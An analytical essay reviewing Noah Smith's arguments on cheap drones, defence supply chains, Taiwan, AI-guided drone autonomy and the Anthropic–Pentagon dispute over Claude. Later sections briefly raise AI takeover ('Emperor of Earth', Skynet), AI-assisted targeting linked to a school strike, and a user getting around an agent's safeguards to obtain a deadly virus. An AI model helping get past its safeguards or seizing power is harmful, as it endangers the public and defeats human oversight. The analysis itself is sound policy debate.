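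Because the quantities are small, stockpiling parts could be a cheaper form of protection. At $500 each, even 4 million complete drones would cost $2 billion, less than a sixth of the price of an aircraft carrier. Batteries deteriorate in storage and radios soon become outdated, but motors and magnets keep well. Another option, recommended in a War on the Rocks article, is for the American military to get better at handling the risks of Chinese technology. Ukraine has fought much of its war with Chinese parts.

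A reader who thought Smith was underrating Europe cited an April 2025 Forbes report that Ukraine was building FPV drones without Chinese parts and at lower cost. The reader added that Europe still has injection molding and is building battery and magnet factories, but conceded that China dominates in scale and that rare earths remain a weakness. Shaheds avoid part of the supply problem because they have combustion engines, which Western countries make in huge numbers. Smith acknowledges that larger drones can use combustion engines, so his supply argument is mainly about small drones, although a Shahed still needs electronics.

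### What Washington has tried

Smith's 2023 essay has the fullest list of remedies. He wanted the government to use the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct private industry toward military needs, and to pass a subsidy law for drones modeled on the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes semiconductor factories. He also called for multiyear contracts, several suppliers for each product and more military spending, paid for with higher taxes or cuts to programs such as health care. He wanted allies to build ships and ammunition, and proposed repealing the Jones Act to allow this, but that law covers cargo carried between American ports, and a different law restricts building Navy ships abroad. In 2024, he added tariffs on militarily useful Chinese goods and a large common market among other countries, so that their manufacturers could match China's scale.

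The government has made the most progress on promising to buy drones. Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll said in November 2025 that the Army was buying about 50,000 a year and wanted at least a million within two or three years. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program set aside about $1 billion for some 300,000 cheap attack drones. That is more than $3,000 each, at least six times what Ukraine pays for a basic FPV drone. The Pentagon now says it will buy millions in the coming years (Faisal, 2026, *Pentagon in Talks With GM and Ford to Mass-Produce Military Drones*).

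Production is far behind these targets. Bloomberg said in an October 2026 feature that the United States was starting at "basically zero" in building cheap military drones. China publishes no comparable figure for its military, but DJI and other Chinese companies dominate the much larger civilian market, and their factories could presumably make military models. Smith wrote in 2024 that America still led in military drones, apparently meaning large aircraft such as the $33 million Reaper. That lead would do little to help America make small drones by the million.

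The Pentagon's talks with General Motors, Ford and the parts maker Magna are the nearest thing yet to Smith's wartime model. The carmakers would supply parts to drone companies, many of which are small and have little experience of mass production. General Motors is considering making motors about the size of those in a riding lawn mower, which would address one of the worst shortages. But the talks are preliminary and profit margins are an obstacle, according to *Pentagon reportedly in talks with GM, Ford to scale US military drone* (Betz, 2026). So far the carmakers are free to refuse, though the government could press harder with the Defense Production Act, which Biden used for heat pumps and Trump for minerals.

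The tax law that Congress passed in July 2025 ended credits for people who buy electric cars but kept the main credit for making batteries, with new limits on Chinese involvement. It also set aside about $1.4 billion to expand the manufacture of small drones. The law is better for factories than the House bill Smith attacked in June, but it falls well short of the lasting support for both buyers and makers that he proposed. The United States has not formed a common market with its allies, and Trump has instead put tariffs on many of them.

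The government is also trying to spend more on munitions. The American Mind's *How the U.S. Can Restore Its Arsenal* calls the Pentagon's latest request the most aggressive in modern history, but warns that "appropriations do not produce weapons." Smith made much the same point in 2023. The Pentagon was already planning to make more of some key missiles before the Iran war, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Iran War’s Hard Lessons* expects this to take years.

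### Can governments pick winners?

Many economists doubt that officials should choose industries at all. Econlib's *The Lure of Yesteryear Manufacturing* argues that bringing back old factories would take workers away from jobs where they produce and earn more. Smith answers that military need sometimes makes the choice obvious, as it did with railroads, steel, cars and semiconductors. He is probably right that an army needs motors and batteries whatever they cost. But all four of his examples are successes, and knowing that a country needs batteries doesn't tell officials which company or design to support.

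Patrick Collison sets out a different objection in *Manufacturing Matters*, that a country can't choose to win "in drones but not in dishwashers", because manufacturing depends so heavily on scale and supplier networks. Smith would mostly agree, since his stack goes into both. If the objection is right, though, the task is much larger and more expensive than building a drone industry.

Smith has become more cautious about industrial policy. In *Updated thoughts on industrial policy*, Smith (2026) complains that the term now covers too many policies to be useful, and notes that a recent World Bank report supports industrial parks but questions the value of subsidies and tariffs. He writes that China's subsidies have set off price wars that wipe out profits, and that the subsidies may leave its banks full of bad loans. *Let the Chinese cars in*, from January 2026, proposes admitting Chinese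 electric cars if their makers buy parts locally. This could build American suppliers faster than a tariff would, but it would help in a war only if the factories could run without shipments from China.

Guaranteed purchases avoid some of these problems. In *Why Isn't the USA the World's Leader in Drone Production?*, the economist Matthew Kahn (2026) blames the Pentagon's procurement rules for America's position. He proposes that the military promise to buy a minimum number of any drone that meets basic requirements, even one designed by students in a dorm room. The government would still have to know what it needs, but not guess who can make it. Smith also wanted guaranteed demand, and this seems the best supported of his remedies, because American drone makers lack large orders as well as parts.

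A huge permanent stock of drones could still be wasteful, because designs change so fast that it might be useless within a few years, and money spent on it would not go to air defense or submarines. Smith's emphasis on the ability to produce drones partly answers this, since a factory can switch to a new design, but keeping the factory open still costs money every year.

### The Taiwan Strait

Smith worries most about a Chinese attack on Taiwan, and more drones would help deter an amphibious invasion. In June 2026 Raymond Greene, America's de facto ambassador there, urged Taiwan to become "a hornet's nest of air, surface, and subsurface drones", according to the Stimson Center (2026). Landing craft must approach known beaches slowly and unload under fire, which makes them good targets for FPV drones. The strait is about 130 kilometers wide at its narrowest, too far for these drones to reach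 Chinese ports, but longer-range drones and uncrewed boats could attack the fleet as it crosses.

A blockade would be harder to stop. Chinese ships could stay far from shore and wait for Taiwan to run short of food and fuel, as one of Smith's readers suggested. Unlike Ukraine, Taiwan can't receive supplies across a friendly land border. In either case, the drones already on the island when the fighting starts would matter most, because an American factory making a million a month would be of little use if nobody could deliver them.

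This is a gap in Smith's argument, which is mostly about who can produce more after the first few weeks. The ability to produce more later could still deter China from starting a war it expected to drag on, but factories that need a year to get going won't deter a government that expects to win quickly. Taiwan urgently needs to build and store drones, preferably using its own suppliers. The Stimson Center says joint production with the United States could help, but will require investment, political compromise and compliance with complicated American rules.

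Drones also can't do the whole job. *The Drone and AI Delusion*, by the pseudonymous military writer Secretary of Defense Rock (2025), criticized a speech in Taipei by Palmer Luckey, the founder of the American weapons company Anduril, for mistaking "tactical disruption for strategic transformation." Sinking landing craft might defeat an invasion without ending a blockade or a missile campaign. Another of Smith's readers argued that American bombers and submarines could destroy China's battery factories faster than China could replace them. That would mean attacking the mainland of a nuclear power with long-range missiles, which the Iran war had already made scarce. Reason reports that in May 2026, acting Navy Secretary Hung Cao told Congress the United States was pausing arms sales to Taiwan to save munitions for that war. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth soon denied any connection between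 the war and the arms sales.

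## What does he think AI changes in war, and who should control it?

Smith regards human-piloted drones as a step toward drones that fly themselves. Jamming can cut the pilot's radio link, pilots take months to train, and each can usually fly only one drone at a time. Software that did the flying would remove these limits and let many drones attack together. In March 2026 he also argued that the large AI models built by companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI are becoming weapons in their own right, and that no government will leave them in private hands.

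### How much of the flying does AI do?

In his Latent Space interview, Azhnyuk divides autonomy into five levels. At the first, terminal guidance, a human picks the target and software steers the drone over the last stretch. The higher levels add dropping bombs, finding targets and deciding to attack them, navigating, and finally taking off and landing. He treats swarming as a separate ability that designers can combine with any level.

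Terminal guidance is already in regular use. The pilot flies the drone as far as 30 kilometers, locks onto a target from about 500 meters away, and lets the drone finish the attack alone. This helps even without jamming, because a diving drone often drops behind a hill or below the horizon and the pilot loses the video just before impact. More than 50 Ukrainian units were using The Fourth Law's systems by April, according to DroneXL (2026). The Fourth Law's sister company, Odd Systems, was then still testing drones that choose targets from a stored database and attack them inside a fixed zone with no operator.

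Azhnyuk, The Fourth Law's chief executive, told Smith that full autonomy "is happening as we speak." Four months later, Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, reported that every uncrewed system still needed at least one human pilot. Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026) also describes swarming as immature. Azhnyuk himself called the state of swarming "overstated" in January, which is persuasive because he sells autonomy. Ukraine trained over 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and is recruiting more, so its commanders don't seem to expect software to replace pilots soon.

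The interview confirms the rise in success from 20% to 71%, which cut the cost per success from $2,500 to about $700, but the figures are for a single operator, call sign Grom. When his hosts asked what counted as success, Azhnyuk explained that a drone may damage a target without destroying it, or hit without exploding, but he didn't say which outcomes Grom had counted.

The guidance module costs about $70 according to DroneXL or $300 according to Steckler. Including it raises the cost per success to about $800 or $1,130, still less than half the original figure. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports a similar improvement for AI navigation, from 10–20% to 70–80%, but notes that the strikes are not very precise. AI guidance very probably makes drones much more effective, though Grom's results may be better than average.

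Azhnyuk's estimate for full autonomy is much harder to believe. He says it would make an FPV drone 10,000 times more capable, because 100 times as many people could use it, missions would succeed 10 times as often, and each drone would be 10 times as useful if it could drop bombs and return. But a pilot who succeeds one time in five can improve at most fivefold, and Grom, at 71%, could improve by less than half. And 100 times as many users would help only if the army had drones for them. Smith didn't question the numbers and called the drones "superhuman."

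### Why might the US military be slow?

Steckler sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, testing, integration into existing units, and the need for human approval. He uses autonomous drones as his main example.

The technical problem is worst for the small drones that interest Smith most. They can't carry a large computer or battery, and the image-recognition models that fit on them perform roughly 30% worse than laboratory versions. Models that can reason about what they see are too slow for combat. Steckler thinks the United States may end up with many cheap drones flown by people and far fewer large autonomous ones. That would conflict with Smith's original forecast, which requires autonomy to be cheap. But these technical limits may not last long. Steckler notes that small processors are improving,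 and Azhnyuk says an inexpensive computer can now run a language model that was among the best in the world 18 months earlier.

The obstacles inside the military may last longer. The Pentagon's Replicator program promised thousands of autonomous weapons within two years but had delivered only hundreds by its August 2025 deadline, most of them a model costing about $100,000 each. The Army also spent a decade pairing Apache helicopters with Shadow drones, which couldn't fly in weather the Apaches could handle. Some units deployed without the drones, while Steckler's squadron won an award partly for its commitment to the pairing. In 2024 a Navy captain fighting the Houthis in Yemen put off installing an AI update because he wasn't sure how it would behave in combat.

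These examples don't show how much delay each obstacle causes. One of Steckler's cases is also encouraging: a tiny company called SpektreWorks won a $30 million contract in summer 2025 for LUCAS, an attack drone copied from the Shahed, and American forces were using it in combat within a year. Still, his main conclusion fits Smith's theory that societies must reorganize before new weapons can transform war. Steckler expects a major war to remove most of the obstacles, but perhaps too late to help. That is a good reason to start training and experimenting now, even for someone who doubts that today's armies are obsolete.

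### Did AI fail in Iran?

The defense analyst John Arquilla thinks faster AI targeting has made American air power more dangerous to civilians without making it more successful. *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla, 2026) focuses on the Maven Smart System, which combines data from satellites, drones and other sources to help choose targets. On the first day of the Iran war, an American strike killed 150 people at an elementary school, 120 of them children. Arquilla reports that the targeting data predated the school, which had opened a decade earlier. A human approved the strike, but nobody checked recent satellite images.

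He blames the Air Force's obsession with speed. He calculates that at about 500 targets a day, each one gets just under three minutes of thought. That assumes the military considers targets one at a time. Twenty teams working around the clock could spend almost an hour on each. But more time helps only if people use it to check the computer's suggestions, and Arquilla argues that people tend to defer to the computer.

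Steckler's figures suggest that a shortage of targets didn't hold the campaign back. An official said that Maven's image recognition raised the number of targets the military could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that Anthropic's model Claude raised it to 5,000. American forces struck about 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. They could already find targets much faster than they could hit them, and hitting them didn't bring strategic success. Bombing also failed to win the Vietnam War, long before Maven, so the result in Iran is better evidence about bombing than about AI. The campaign also didn't test the autonomous drones Smith has in mind.

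The strike on the school does count against another of Azhnyuk's predictions. He told Smith that within five to ten years it will be immoral to use weapons without AI, because these will be more likely to hit the wrong thing. Better aim would not have saved the children, because the people who chose the target had made the mistake. His argument may still hold for a mortar that lands half a kilometer off.

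### Anthropic and the Department of War

While Claude was helping to select targets in Iran, its maker, Anthropic, was fighting with the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Anthropic's contract barred the military from using Claude to kill without human involvement or to spy on Americans en masse. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use," according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. Amodei refused, and on March 3 Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, a label the government had previously reserved for foreign adversaries.

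Amodei said autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defense, but that today's models were too unreliable to control them, and he offered to help improve them. Hegseth had also threatened to force Anthropic to cooperate under the Defense Production Act. As The Argument's *Anthropic is somehow both too dangerous to allow and essential* points out, it makes little sense to call the same product a security threat and a wartime necessity.

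Smith expected the two sides to reach an agreement, but they went to court, and the dispute is still unresolved. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticizing it. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington backed the Pentagon by two votes to one in a separate case under a different law. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from doing military work, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports the dissenting judge's reply that the law doesn't treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk. On October 13 Anthropic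 asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought in November that the court would probably agree to do so.

### The monopoly on force

Smith responded to the dispute in March with *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* He dislikes Hegseth's methods and counts Amodei as a friend, but he sides with the state on the question of power. A government that a private army could defeat can't enforce laws or protect anyone, so every state needs a monopoly on force, which is why Americans may own guns but not nuclear bombs. People in the industry, including Amodei, expect frontier AI (the most capable models) to become at least as powerful as nuclear weapons. If they are right, whoever controls it could rule the world, and Smith writes that Amodei would be "the Emperor of Earth." No state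 would allow this, so states will try to seize control first. Smith concludes that Anthropic must either try to overthrow the nation-state or submit to it, sees "no third option," and recommends submitting.

He takes much of this from the technology analyst Ben Thompson. In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, Thompson argued that the United States can't tolerate an independent power that might rival its military. Thompson conceded that current models are nowhere near that powerful, so his argument depends on a forecast.

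Even if the forecast is right, it doesn't fit the dispute very well. Smith is worried about who possesses the most powerful AI, whereas Hegseth wanted Anthropic to drop two limits on how the military used Claude. If Anthropic had agreed, it would still have owned Claude and could have built something stronger. The podcaster Robert Wiblin makes a related objection, that a government truly afraid of private superweapons would regulate the whole industry, protect the designs from China and ask Congress for new laws. The US government instead punished one company and signed a contract with a competitor.

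Other critics defend Anthropic's right to refuse. Dean Ball, who wrote much of Trump's AI Action Plan, agrees that the military probably shouldn't accept policy limits from a supplier. But he thinks it should then have canceled the contract, and that by threatening to ruin the company it told every business that its property is safe only while it obeys. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, the blogger Scott Alexander points out that the Pentagon signed a contract containing the restrictions and then wanted to change them, though he acknowledges that the exact text isn't public. Both men leave the military free to buy from someone else, which seems enough to protect its control over its own operations.

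Smith answers that such objections miss a deeper truth. When a reader of Noahpinion complained that he was ignoring the law, Smith agreed that Trump and Hegseth were behaving lawlessly but repeated that states never willingly give up their monopoly on force. This may well be right as a prediction, but it doesn't follow that a company should submit. Wiblin accuses Thompson of sliding from what powerful people will do to what everyone should accept, and Smith makes the same jump. He would also need to argue that resistance is hopeless or would do more harm than good. So far it hasn't been hopeless. Anthropic has won one case and lost another. The ruling against it lets the Pentagon bar Claude from defense work, which is much narrower than the ban Hegseth first announced on all business with military contractors.

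A third option is regulation by law. A company can challenge an official's demands in court and obey the verdict without overthrowing the state. Private firms already build many of America's weapons under laws that restrict whom they can sell to, without threatening the state's monopoly on force. Thompson himself wants new laws and stronger oversight. A law alone wouldn't restrain the owner of an AI powerful enough to defeat an army, which is a reason to pass the law and start enforcing it before AI becomes that powerful.

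### A weapon in everyone's hands

In the essay, Smith also worries about ordinary users of AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves and can now act on a harmful plan as well as describe it. He imagines an angry teenager getting around an agent's safeguards and using it to obtain a deadly virus, and he also fears cyberattacks that cause physical damage. He thinks an attack is extremely likely, because people eventually misuse every technology. Society tolerates dangerous machines such as cars because they are useful, and he accepts that agents are useful too. But he thinks nobody regulates agents as weapons mainly because nobody has yet used one to cause a catastrophe.

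Several readers would control physical materials instead. One, a biomedical researcher, said that making such a virus would take human staff, a tightly controlled laboratory and regulated supplies. Another argued that AI only provides information, and that governments control the process of building a nuclear bomb more than the knowledge of how to do it. Smith replied that an agent that can crash cars or blow up a gas plant is a weapon. Controls on laboratories and suppliers are a strong defense against biological attacks, but a cyberattack needs no special materials, so these controls can't replace safeguards on the AI itself.

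Smith doesn't propose a particular set of rules, and his two arguments support different ones. Government control of Anthropic would stop Amodei from becoming an emperor, but customers could still misuse Claude. Neither government control nor a licensing system for American companies would do much to restrict models that anyone can download, which Azhnyuk notes are already available in Russia and North Korea.

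### What has the government done since?

The US government has since moved toward controlling frontier AI, as Smith predicted. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary system giving officials access to top models up to 30 days before release. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes these steps and calls the result de facto licensing, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

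This supports Smith's prediction better than the contract dispute did, because the government was restricting the models themselves. But it restored access to them within three weeks and left Anthropic privately owned. Congress is considering more formal rules. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, which would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December. If one passes, it will create the third option that Smith ruled out.

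### Can he want both?

Two months after warning about AI as a superweapon, Smith urged armies to reorganize around drones, which he expects AI to fly. The positions are compatible if the AI is simple. Software that follows a truck for 500 meters can't plan a coup, and a state could buy millions of copies without giving anyone control of a superintelligence.

The conflict appears when AI begins to direct the battle. In the interview, Smith asked about a "level six," in which one AI would act as the general and choose targets across the whole battlefield. Azhnyuk said this was already technically possible, but deploying it widely would be harder. Asked about the dangers, he said the AI could make bad decisions, including about which soldiers on its own side to risk. He added that thinking about safety shouldn't slow development, because an enemy might develop the system first. Smith's March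 essay gives a reason to slow down anyway. He suspects that Anthropic's real fear was that military work would teach AI to see people as threats, and he notes that Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, began as an American military system.

Giving the government control doesn't remove the danger that worried Smith in 2014, when he wrote that rulers with robot armies would no longer need the people's support. That would be as true of a president with an obedient AI army as of a company founder. The limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance therefore matter more than his essay allows, though an elected legislature would be better suited to set them than Anthropic. The existing Pentagon directive requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," and Steckler notes that this wording leaves a great deal to the people applying it.
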